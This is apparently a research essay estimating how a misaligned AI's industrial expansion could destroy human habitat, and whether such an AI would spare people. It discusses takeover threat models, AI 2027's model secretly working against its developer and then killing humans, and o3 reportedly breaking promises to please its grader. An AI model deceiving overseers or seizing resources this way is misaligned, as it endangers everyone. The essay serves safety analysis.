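Old and ill people would die at much lower temperatures. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates survival limits between 25.8°C and 34.1°C for young adults and between 21.9°C and 33.7°C for older ones, with the lowest limits in dry heat. *Reclassifying lethal heat* finds that none of the lethal heatwaves it catalogues passed 35°C, and that 56.5% stayed below 25°C. People therefore start dying well below 35°C, which roughly marks the point where nobody without air conditioning could survive.

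Light construction wouldn't make the whole planet that hot. Building one kilogram of machinery per square metre of land with fuel or nuclear power would warm the air by about 3°C. Vecellio and colleagues expect heat beyond human limits to start appearing in the Americas at 3°C above preindustrial temperatures and in Australia at 4°C, so this warming would kill many people, but most could live through a month of it. Sherwood and Huber calculated that the first regions would pass 35°C with about 7°C of warming, and that most of the places where people now live would pass it with 11 or 12°C. Only much heavier construction, or years of very high power use, would release enough heat for that.

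People near the machines would face worse conditions than these averages suggest. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, which makes the surrounding air warmer and more humid, and sweating cools the body less in humid air.

### Darkness, air and soil

Solar panels on the ground shade only what is beneath them, but replicators floating in the air, or mirrors and panels in orbit, could block sunlight from reaching fields the AI never touched. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, 2025) cites estimates that global catastrophes could destroy up to about 90% of staple crops in the worst year. Complete darkness would destroy the rest. Even if the sky went black in two days, as in Freitas's fastest scenario, people with stored food and fuel could live for months, but they would die of hunger and cold, most of them within a year.

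Suffocation is a much more distant danger. Freitas calculates that burning a mass of sugar equal to the whole biosphere would use about 5.3 trillion tonnes of oxygen, or 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Without plants to replace it, eight billion people would take about 4,000 years to use another 1% by breathing.

Carbon dioxide would cause trouble sooner than the loss of oxygen. Freitas estimates that the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, contains 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would use 2% to 5% of the oxygen in the air, but if none of the carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea, it would make up 0.5% to 1% of the air. The usual limit for a working day is 0.5%. People can survive at these concentrations, so the extra warming would be a bigger threat than breathing the gas.

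Contaminated soil would also take years to have much effect. The panels in Binder's solar power system contain about 2.4 grams of lead per square metre of land. If they broke up and all the lead mixed into the top ten centimetres of soil, it would add roughly 18 milligrams per kilogram, which is similar to what ordinary soil already contains. But if the panels were replaced every year without recycling, after a decade the soil would contain close to 200 milligrams per kilogram, the level at which American regulators become concerned about children playing in a garden. Factories could release far more dangerous substances, and an AI would have little reason to filter their emissions because it doesn't breathe. Those releases could kill people downwind within hours, but covering the planet with a lethal dose would take an enormous quantity.

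### Would anyone survive?

A small amount of farmland left untouched could keep many people alive. Today's cropland could feed perhaps 14 billion people if they ate everything grown on it, so 1% of it could feed 140 million. Survivors would run out of fertiliser, pesticide and tractor fuel, and *Crop Yield Reductions in a Loss of Industry* predicts that yields would then fall by 35% to 48%. That would still leave enough food for 70 to 90 million people. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to take practically all the farmland or make the air, water or climate unliveable everywhere.

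At a doubling time of one day, the built area would grow from 99% to 100% of the land in about 20 minutes. Growth would actually slow near the end, because the last places left would be cliffs, bogs and glaciers, which are awkward to build on. Few people could feed themselves there. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* contrasts the AI's industry with nuclear explosions, which have a blast radius, and pandemics, which antibodies can stop. The industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy, so a valley it left alone in the first month might be gone by the tenth year.

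Submarine crews could escape for a while. A large nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water, but it carries only about three months of food for a crew of around 150. The crew could fish, as long as sea life survived and the AI didn't build over the sea.

People in bunkers could survive much longer. A thousand people each eating 600 grams of grain a day need about 220 tonnes a year, so one medium-sized cargo ship could carry enough for a century. But grain keeps for only a few decades, even when it is dry and sealed. After that, the survivors would have to grow food under lamps, which takes very roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts of electricity per person, or a power plant of 5 to 10 megawatts for all thousand. They would also need to get rid of the plant's heat, and if the air outside had become too hot to live in, they could not survive a long failure of the cooling system.

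In most other catastrophes, a shelter only has to outlast the danger. After a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, the sky clears within years, and people can come out and plant crops. Habitat destruction would leave no habitable surface to return to, so the shelter would have to become a permanent settlement that made its own spare parts, medicines and lamps while the AI used nearly all the planet's materials. A few thousand people might last for decades that way, but it is hard to see how they could last for centuries unless the AI let them.

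Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that human survival would depend far more on the AIs choosing to spare people than on bunkers. Its rough guess is that, if misaligned AIs took over, industrial expansion would have a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. But if the AIs had no motive at all to keep people alive, it expects the expansion to leave no survivors. That prediction is better supported than the percentages, at least for an AI that never stops building.

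### What people have done to other species

The fate of other species is strong evidence that indifference alone can cause extinction. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, found that about a million of the world's estimated eight million species face extinction, and that changes in land use have damaged nature on land more than anything else.

An animal population can also be doomed while some of its members are still alive. IPBES estimated that more than 500,000 land species no longer have enough habitat to survive in the long run, unless people restore some of it. Ecologists call such delayed extinctions an extinction debt. A forest fragment may hold fifty birds of a species for decades, until a bad winter or a fire kills the last of them. Humans in scattered bunkers would be in a similar position.

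The record of extinctions caused by humans gives weaker support to the idea that everyone would die. IPBES counted at least 680 vertebrate species that people had driven to extinction since the 16th century, about 1% of the total, and hunting and introduced predators killed off many of those. Ecologists often use the rule that the number of species in an area rises with roughly the fourth root of its size. By that rule, destroying 90% of a habitat eventually eliminates about 44% of its species, and destroying 99% eliminates about 68%. Humans have always left some habitat, partly because they expand slowly and partly because they like having some wild places, but an AI that covered everything would leave much less.

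Some animals, such as rats, pigeons and cockroaches, have thrived as humans expanded because they can live in cities on what people drop. Humans would not be able to live off machines in the same way, because the machines' main waste products would be heat and scrap.

Unlike other animals, people can also see what is coming. They can store food, move, sabotage machines and try to negotiate, so they might survive losses that would wipe out another clever but less organised animal. The same abilities make them more dangerous to the AI than beetles are to a farmer, which is why many writers, including a contributor to *But why would the AI kill us?*, expect a deliberate attack before any open construction. Bargaining would work best early on, while the AI still needed human workers, laboratories or electricity. Once its own factories covered even 3% of the land, five days before the end, people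 would have little to offer that it couldn't take.

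## Would it be cheap for the AI to spare people, and would it?

A common objection to the scenario is that Earth's resources are tiny compared with those in space. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and almost all of that misses the planets. An AI that wanted energy could collect it in space and leave people their daylight, so it seems odd that it would insist on using the planet where people live.

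### The Earth's share of the sunlight

By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

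Yudkowsky answers the objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* by arguing that even a small loss gives the AI a reason not to spare Earth. He compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to about $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. If he did, it would be mainly because he wanted to, not because he is rich.

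This defeats the usual form of the objection, because an AI that could easily spare people would still need a reason to. It leaves open whether an AI would want to spare them. In *Transcript*, a record of a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would spare people if it cared about them by even "a very tiny fraction". So although the size of space can't give the AI a motive, it matters a little because it affects how weak a motive would be enough.

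Keeping people alive would take much less energy than the Earth receives from the sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food under lamps would take about 10 kilowatts per person, or 80 terawatts in total, which is still only about one part in 2,000.

Leaving the Earth its natural sunlight would take more than giving up the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that fall on it. Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a collection of solar collectors in separate orbits, at about Mercury's distance. The Earth gets full daylight only if the whole face of the Sun is visible, so the gap in the swarm must be about 860,000 kilometres wide. That is about 14 millionths of the swarm, or 30,000 times the Earth's share. The AI could catch most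 of the extra light with more collectors farther out. But collectors at Mercury's distance circle the Sun in 88 days, so each would have to turn edge-on whenever it crossed the line between the Sun and the Earth. The AI would have to keep this up forever, because the Earth would slowly darken if it stopped.

### Three galaxies a year

If an AI had ambitions beyond the solar system, the sunlight it gave up to spare people would be trivial compared with the time it lost. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the longer the AI is delayed, the more distant galaxies move out of its reach.

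Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how quickly. Anything that leaves the Earth today, even at the speed of light, can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about 3 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The proportion is much the same for any ship that travels at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. (If the expansion turns out not to keep accelerating, these limits may not apply.)

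Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the AI left people the Sun for good, it would give up at most one part in 10²¹ of those stars. It would lose at least 200 billion times as much from a year's delay. How much the AI would lose by sparing people therefore depends almost entirely on how long doing so would delay it.

Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt reaches the same conclusion in his notes on deaths from AI takeover, and guesses how long different ways of sparing people would delay the AI. Moving everyone into shelters while machines take over the surface would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and growing in space instead would probably delay it by less than a year, and he is fairly confident the delay would be less than three years. Storing scans of people's brains might take a trillionth of the AI's resources,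 equivalent to a delay of about two days.

| Way of sparing people | What the AI gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Store brain scans | About 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| Move people into shelters | 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| Leave the Earth intact | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Leave the Earth intact, with slower growth in space | 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Let people keep the Sun afterwards | 1 star | At most 1 in 10²¹ |

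These figures apply to a patient AI with no competitors. An AI that valued each year's results 1% less than the previous year's would lose 1% by waiting a year, 50 million times the loss in the table. It would also have almost no interest in other galaxies, since even the nearest large one is 2.5 million light years away. It would care most about the energy and materials within easy reach, which are on the Earth. But Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

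Competition would give an AI even more to lose by sparing people. If several AIs were expanding at once, one that paused for even a few weeks to build shelters could fall far behind. It might sincerely care about people and still not risk pausing. The AIs could agree to pause together, but only if each could check that the others had paused.

### Starting on Mercury

The delay arises because the first factories have to be built on Earth, where the AI, its laboratories and its power supply already are. Yudkowsky expects the AI to use the planet's surface because it could leave slightly earlier by consuming all the energy within easy reach.

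*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Soares, adds that the AI can use both the Sun and living things for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. That seems about right for land, but it is little energy by the standards of a Dyson swarm. Even if all living matter were sugar, burning it would release only as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in five days, or as the Sun gives off in a fifth of a millisecond. The fuel would be valuable only early on, when an AI with as much power as humanity uses today would need about 140 years to generate the same amount of energy.

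Expansion to other galaxies takes far more energy than the Earth can supply. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, design a launch of self-copying probes to every galaxy within range. In their most energy-hungry version, each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and enough fusion fuel to slow down on arrival, which brings it to 15 tonnes. Two probes leave for each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. A Dyson swarm could power the whole launch with six hours of the Sun's output, even after losing five-sixths of the energy to inefficiency. Solar panels on all the Earth's land would need about 14 million years. (The result depends heavily on the tiny replicator. If it had to weigh 500 tonnes, the swarm would need 11,400 years.)

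An AI that wanted other galaxies would therefore have to move most of its industry off the Earth fairly soon. Covering the Earth would only help it get started, and it might need much less than that. Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors that beam energy back to the machines. They assume that processing the material takes five years, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting it, and that half of the material is usable. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the planet is removed in the last four.

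Their assumptions also give an estimate of how much time the Earth's surface could save. In a year, one watt lifts enough material to make collectors that deliver about 135 watts, but these start working five years later. If r is the yearly growth rate, steady growth has to satisfy:

r = 135 × e^(−5r)

The solution is r ≈ 0.98, so the power doubles about every eight months. If the AI first covered a large part of the Earth and could then send a thousand times as much equipment to Mercury, it would finish about seven years sooner, which is worth roughly 20 galaxies. But the five-year wait is a cautious guess about human engineering. If processing took one month, the power would double every 12 days, and the same head start would save less than four months. This supports Greenblatt's guess of under a year, at least for an AI with very fast machines. The AI would also avoid the limits on how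 much heat it could give off on the Earth.

Soares points out that building in space wouldn't by itself save anyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors and left no gap. On the Mercury timetable, people would have nearly normal sunlight for more than 25 years and then lose it within a few years. An indifferent AI that left Earth to build in space would therefore only delay the harm.

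Sparing people would also create a security risk for the AI. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Ord notes that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if waiting raises its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, if leaving people free gave them more than a one in 5 billion chance of ruining the AI's plans, that risk would be worse for the AI than a year's delay.

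The AI could reduce that risk without killing anyone, for example by taking away everyone's computers and watching what they do. Guarding people would use very few resources compared with what the AI would lose from a year's delay. But this makes an AI that barely cared about people much more likely to keep them in closely watched shelters than to leave them the Earth and let them run it.

### Would it care by a billionth?

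Greenblatt and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano think an AI could easily care enough to spare people, given how few resources that would take. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* traces the argument to a series of posts by Soares and to Christiano's reply that AIs might be somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals.

Christiano's evidence is that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, devote far more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of creatures too weak to demand it. He claims only that one shouldn't be confident an AI would be a million times less kind than this single example, not that it would be generous. Human preferences are a jumble from many sources, and the more jumbled a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that some small part of them is kind. Training is unlikely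 to remove such a small part, since acting on it uses almost none of the AI's resources. AI systems also learn from human writing, in a setting where treating people well is usually rewarded.

Soares replies that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and most of them don't leave the creatures alive and free. He might spend $5 to satisfy the wishes of all the world's fish, for example, but if the same $5 could set them on a path to becoming wiser beings who understood friendship, he would rather do that, even though the fish might reasonably object. An AI with an equally faint concern for people might likewise prefer to turn them into something it liked better. Christiano answers that anyone who really wants to help will notice when the creatures hate the help, and will try something else. The exchange led Soares to take somewhat more seriously the possibility that an AI would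 preserve existing people but warp them, and he gave it at least one chance in a thousand.

Christiano's argument from human kindness is stronger than it first looks. People have driven many species to extinction despite caring about them, but that doesn't show that a millionth of an AI's resources would be too little to spare humans. A millionth of the world's yearly output is only about a hundred million dollars, and leaving enough wild land for every species would cost far more. An AI could spare humans for a much smaller share of its resources. The argument is still an inference from one species, though, and that species evolved to live in groups.

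A more damaging problem is that an AI could "care a little" about people and still refuse to give up a tiny share of its resources to spare them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly prefers people alive, but would get more from three extra galaxies, will take the galaxies. It doesn't matter to such an AI that three galaxies are a tiny fraction of the total, because it compares people with the galaxies themselves, which contain hundreds of billions of stars.

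A reader of the version on Redwood Research's own site supposes that the AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would then lose it 8 billion units, which is more than the solar system is worth to it. The reader concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. By Ord's figures, however, it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes, because a year's delay would lose it 300 trillion units if a galaxy has 100 billion stars.

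Greenblatt describes a different kind of caring, in which the AI would put a billionth of whatever it owns towards keeping people alive. He thinks this is natural because people constantly care this way. Even a committed utilitarian, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that people behave like this because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't share this weakness.

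Some human restraint does seem to come from miscalculating how much there is to gain, but probably not all of it. Many people refuse to kill because they think existing people have a claim on them. An AI could have a rule like that. But the AI in this scenario covers the Earth in weeks because it wants as much as possible as soon as possible, which makes it close to the kind of AI that would spend everything on one goal.

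An AI with a faint interest in people might also not want them as they are. Commenters suggest it could prefer imitations that take fewer resources, such as crude simulated humans who praise its work. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly in the right way, and to keep caring as it becomes more intelligent, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If he is right, an AI that cared in that way would probably not have seized power.

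### Wages and promises

People might instead survive by trading with the AI. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trade with a partner that is worse at making everything, a result called comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example from MIRI's essay, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps some for buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

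The example assumes that Sylvania will go on existing regardless, and that Freedonia can't take its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. Feeding a person takes about 0.19 hectares of cropland. Covered with solar panels, that land would produce about 76 kilowatts, averaged over day and night. To keep it by working, a person would have to do something the AI valued more than what it could do with that power, and it is hard to think what that would be. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built a tool to demonstrate comparative advantage between people and AI, accepts that comparative advantage alone isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

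An earlier promise is more hopeful, because people have a lot to offer while they can still switch the AI off. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over by force and a 90% chance of getting most of what it wants if people cooperate. If people offer to cooperate in return for the AI leaving the Earth alone, which means giving up one part in 5 billion of what it could otherwise have, both sides should be eager to accept.

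Once the AI no longer needs people, they can't punish it for breaking its promise, and it gains a few galaxies by doing so. It would keep the promise only if it cared about promises for their own sake, or if it worried that someone else might later judge it by its record. People would have to find out in advance whether either was true, and present methods are nowhere near good enough for that. The experiments on o3 are also discouraging, because a late snapshot usually broke its word if it thought that would please its grader.

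### Buyers the AI may never meet

Someone other than the people at risk might give the AI something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt considers this a more important reason for hope than kindness, although it is much stranger.

An AI might spare some people in case aliens later want to trade for them. If it spreads across billions of galaxies, it may eventually meet other civilisations, and some of them might give it something in exchange for living humans, out of sympathy or curiosity. The AI wouldn't know when it took over whether this would happen, but keeping a few people alive as a precaution would use little of its resources.

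Another version is acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will. Suppose people in some distant region of the universe, or in another branch of reality if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, have built an AI that does what they want. They might use a little of what they control to further the goals of AIs elsewhere that spare people. An AI clever enough to predict this would gain by sparing people.

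The successful people could also run simulations in which an AI believes it has just taken over the Earth, and reward it if it spares everyone. A real AI couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was, and expected a reward worth a thousandth of the reachable universe, then sparing people would gain it an average of a billionth of the reachable universe. That is five times what it would lose from a year's delay.

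This reasoning has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. There may be many gods who want different things. Different simulators might reward an AI for freezing people in perfect condition or for doing something people would hate. The AI also has to believe in this kind of bargaining. And the rewards have to come from places where people did succeed, so if success is very rare, there isn't much to offer. The reader who proposed the 14-minute AI's values gives about a 1% chance that trade with successful humans elsewhere would save anyone, and 5–10% for trade with aliens.

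Greenblatt thinks it would be enough if even a tiny fraction of the AI's possible trading partners were willing to trade for human survival, because keeping people alive would take so few resources. In the discussion below his notes, he gives a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to use more than one part in ten billion of its resources this way, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody else offers more for a different outcome.

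A commenter objects that the AI would do best to store people instead of keeping them alive. It could offer stored copies to almost any buyer and revive them if the buyer insisted, whereas a living population that had changed for millions of years in a shelter might suit only a few buyers. If that's right, trade makes total extinction less likely but does little for people who want to go on with their lives.

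### People as information

An AI might also spare people to learn from them. Humans are the only technological species it would know about, and studying them could help it predict what other civilisations are like. People also remember a lot that nobody has written down.

But information is easy to copy. In the same passage as the construction scenario, Bostrom remarks that the AI might take human brains apart and scan them, which would be a way to keep what people know without keeping the people. The scans would take up little room. Armstrong and Sandberg put the connections in one brain at about 100 terabytes, and calculate that a diamond using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, the data for everyone alive would fit in about 130 grams, and at the density of DNA, in about seven kilograms.

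A living population would still produce new information, such as how people respond to something they have never seen before. The AI could get most of that by running the scans on a computer, or by keeping a few thousand people alive instead of eight billion. So although curiosity is a fairly good reason to expect a record of humanity to survive, it gives us little reason to expect that most people would.

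### Dead, kept or left behind

These arguments support different outcomes. Everyone might die. People often lump the other outcomes together as "survival": the AI might keep some or all people in shelters or as running copies of their minds, or people might keep the Earth and lose everything beyond it.

The arrangements that would take the fewest resources are the least attractive. Greenblatt warns that an AI with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans but keep everyone alive in a shelter. Keeping people as computer copies would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt doesn't count this as death if they agree to it or would be content with it after thinking it over, but many people would. One commenter suspects that religious people in particular would rather die than have an AI copy them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. Soares, too, has said that his claim that everyone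 will die doesn't rule out something later running copies of them.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if a superintelligence did keep humanity around, it would have no reason to do so badly, so people might live as well as their allotted resources allowed. Their descendants would still have only one star, or perhaps a few, out of at least 10²¹. Someone who mainly wants to see their children grow up may think this a good result, while someone who cares most about what humanity could become over billions of years may think it nearly as bad as extinction.

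The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that no one would survive. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was a little more cautious in an interview with Clearer Thinking shortly before it came out, saying that people "tend to die as a side effect" when an AI that doesn't care about them uses the world's resources. In a critical review, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. But several people who are just as worried about an AI takeover don't accept that it would kill everyone.

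Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Greenblatt originally estimated that a takeover would kill half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. The 25% combines a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, a 4% chance that the AI actively wants people dead, and about a 5% chance that the fighting kills everyone. The 15% is low because he thought an AI was 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.

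He later became more pessimistic about the expansion. He now gives a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity or do something about as bad to them, and a 25% chance of something close to extinction. He gives only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to devote more than one part in ten billion of their resources to people without getting anything in return. By Ord's figures, one part in ten billion corresponds to a delay of six months. That is plenty of time to build shelters by his own estimate, but possibly not enough to leave the Earth intact.

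Others are more pessimistic. The reader on Redwood Research's site puts the chance that an AI would have any of these motives at no more than 10–15%. Another reply to Greenblatt gives an expected death toll of about 89% of people in a takeover, partly because a misaligned AI may not weigh trade-offs as neatly as these arguments assume. Soares thinks the most likely result is that people die, but he isn't sure he would put the chance above 90%.

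All these figures assume a takeover, so they are not estimates of the overall chance that people will die. Without assuming a takeover, Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the same book finds it hard to put the chance of "the full nightmare scenario" in the next decade below 5–10%.

The conditional figures differ so much mainly because it is unclear whether an AI that cared slightly about people would set aside a share of its wealth for them or compare them with whatever else it could have. Nobody has tested this, but a crude test seems possible. Researchers could give a model a task in which it can protect some bystanders by giving up a fixed fraction of what is at stake, then make the total a thousand or a million times larger. A model that protected the bystanders when little was at stake but abandoned them when a lot was would be comparing them with what else it could have. This would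 be weak evidence about a superintelligence, but the current estimates rest on no experiments.

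## Could it happen more slowly, without nanotechnology?

People could also lose their habitat to ordinary factories, if AI and robots ran them and kept building more. Companies and governments might own the factories, and the takeover of land, energy and water might take years or decades. This could happen without molecular manufacturing, a single all-powerful AI or secrecy. But people would see it happening, so there would have to be another reason nobody stopped it.

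### From haircuts to machine tools

A fully automated economy could double about every year, but only with the right mix of industries. Today's rich economies mostly produce consumer goods and services and make few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, from Binder's series, estimates how long changing to that mix would take.

Binder starts with a toy model. Each year, investors put a fraction s of the economy's output into a separate sector run entirely by machines, which reinvests everything it produces and grows at a rate g. If it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the new sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after:

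t = (1/g) × ln(1 + kg/s)

The United States spends about 13% of its output on buildings, equipment and other physical capital. If all of that went to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of output went there, doubling would take about twelve years, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the cut in investment. A boycott that most investors joined would therefore delay the automated sector but not stop it.

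Binder's detailed model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at today's level. In it, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy production is the slowest to grow of the important industries, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Energy production, compared with today | Years after full automation, equipment used as now | Years after full automation, equipment running day and night |
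|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The table leaves out construction delays. Most factories take one or two years to build, and the fastest large ones take about six months. Realistic delays for a robot workforce would push the first doubling in the last column from 2.4 years to about four. Growth also slows if people consume more as the economy expands. Allowing for both effects, Binder expects the first doubling to take four or five years, and thinks it is hard to stretch that estimate much beyond seven.

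Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. Much of this capital is housing, which is no use for making steel, and most of the rest supplies things people need. An AI that didn't care about living standards could free up more of it, but it would still be short of machine tools at first.

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought guess that AI managers directing human workers might raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace those workers. They multiply three very rough factors: two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. The first two factors may partly count the same improvement twice.

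### Whoever grows faster

Competition is the main reason to think people would allow this. Binder writes that "someone would say yes" to the robots. If one American state banned them, he argues, the factories would go up in a neighboring state. If the whole country banned them, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines.

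A country that falls behind loses military power as well as money, since industrial capacity determines how many drones and shells it can make. Suppose two countries start with equal automated industries. One reinvests everything and doubles its industry every year, while the other gives half of its output to its people and doubles its industry every 20 months. After five years the first has four times as much industry as the second, and after ten years 16 times as much.

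Davidson and Hadshar also expect rival states to compete for the military technology that such growth would bring, and think a leading country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In their podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might be better at industrial growth, so that a country that lost the race to build advanced AI could still take the lead in industry.

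The argument explains why countries would keep growing, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they would build on their farmland. If industry doubled every year and could use all other land, sparing the 12% that grows crops would reduce its final size by as much as stopping about two months early, a difference that would decide few wars. The pressure to build on farmland would be stronger in countries like Bangladesh, which have little other land, but they might prefer to build abroad or at sea.

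Nuclear weapons also weaken the argument. A country with enough of them can deter an invasion without matching its rival's industrial output, unless the rival uses its larger industry to build defences that work.

### Companies that mostly sell to each other

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how an economy might stop serving people without anyone deciding that it should. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies without it fall behind, and soon it does most of the managing. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities then trade more and more with each other, until they can operate with no input from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

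For a long time people do very well out of it. Goods are cheap, and the companies retire their workers on generous terms. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts have trouble finding any harm, because American competition law mostly asks whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out. (Oxygen is the least plausible item on the list, because it would last thousands of years.)

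Critch tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back, so changing the whole group's mind can be easier than stopping one member. Likewise, shutting down one reckless company wouldn't help much if competition soon produced another.

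Critch's story depends on competition and also on AI systems whose goals differ from their owners', because a company that did what its shareholders want would presumably not use up the water they drink. In the story, nobody can read the companies' real goals, which are buried in software trained to produce profitable decisions. The story is easiest to believe for shared resources, since companies run by people already drain rivers and overfish seas that they would all like to keep.

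An automated company that needed power could legally buy farmland from its owners, and could easily outbid farmers for it. Solar panels covering the average person's share of the world's cropland, 0.19 hectares, could generate about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At two cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth about $13,000, before subtracting the cost of the panels. The same land planted with wheat produces a crop worth less than $200.

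As farmland disappeared, food would become more expensive and electricity probably cheaper, so people with money could pay to keep some land for crops. The danger is greatest for people who live on wages, because they would have no income to buy food once machines did their jobs. They would need to own a share of the machines or rely on a government that taxed the owners to support them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy and the state step by step, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Binder describes one way this could happen. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, which gave citizens some power over them. Rulers funded by oil often ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

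*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines several accounts of this kind and notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment could bring strikes, a financial crash or a new government long before machines ran everything, and any of these could interrupt AI's progress.

### The robot economy in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, combines a race between countries with an AI that has goals of its own. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, which then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4.

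By mid-2028, the successor is far more intelligent than any human. It runs its own computers and advises most senior officials, who nearly always follow its recommendations. People lose their jobs, but the AI manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. The United States uses it to industrialise quickly and build huge numbers of robots, partly to win the arms race. The robots get special zones at first. By 2030 they have filled these zones and much of the ocean, and they begin to cover prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels.

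In AI 2027, the people living between the industrial zones are now in the way of the AI's expansion, so it infects almost everyone with biological weapons and triggers them in mid-2030. According to the scenario's summary, the AI then keeps industrialising and launches self-copying probes into space. The scenario therefore begins with slow habitat destruction and ends with something like Bostrom's strike. Humans willingly build most of the physical power that the AI later uses against them.

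The timetable in "AI 2027" is much faster than Binder's. He finds that energy production can't double in the first two years after full automation, even with full reinvestment, but the scenario's robots fill their zones in about two years. The scenario therefore needs technology well beyond today's. Its AI does a century of thinking in six months, but as with molecular factories, thinking alone might not be enough to develop that technology.

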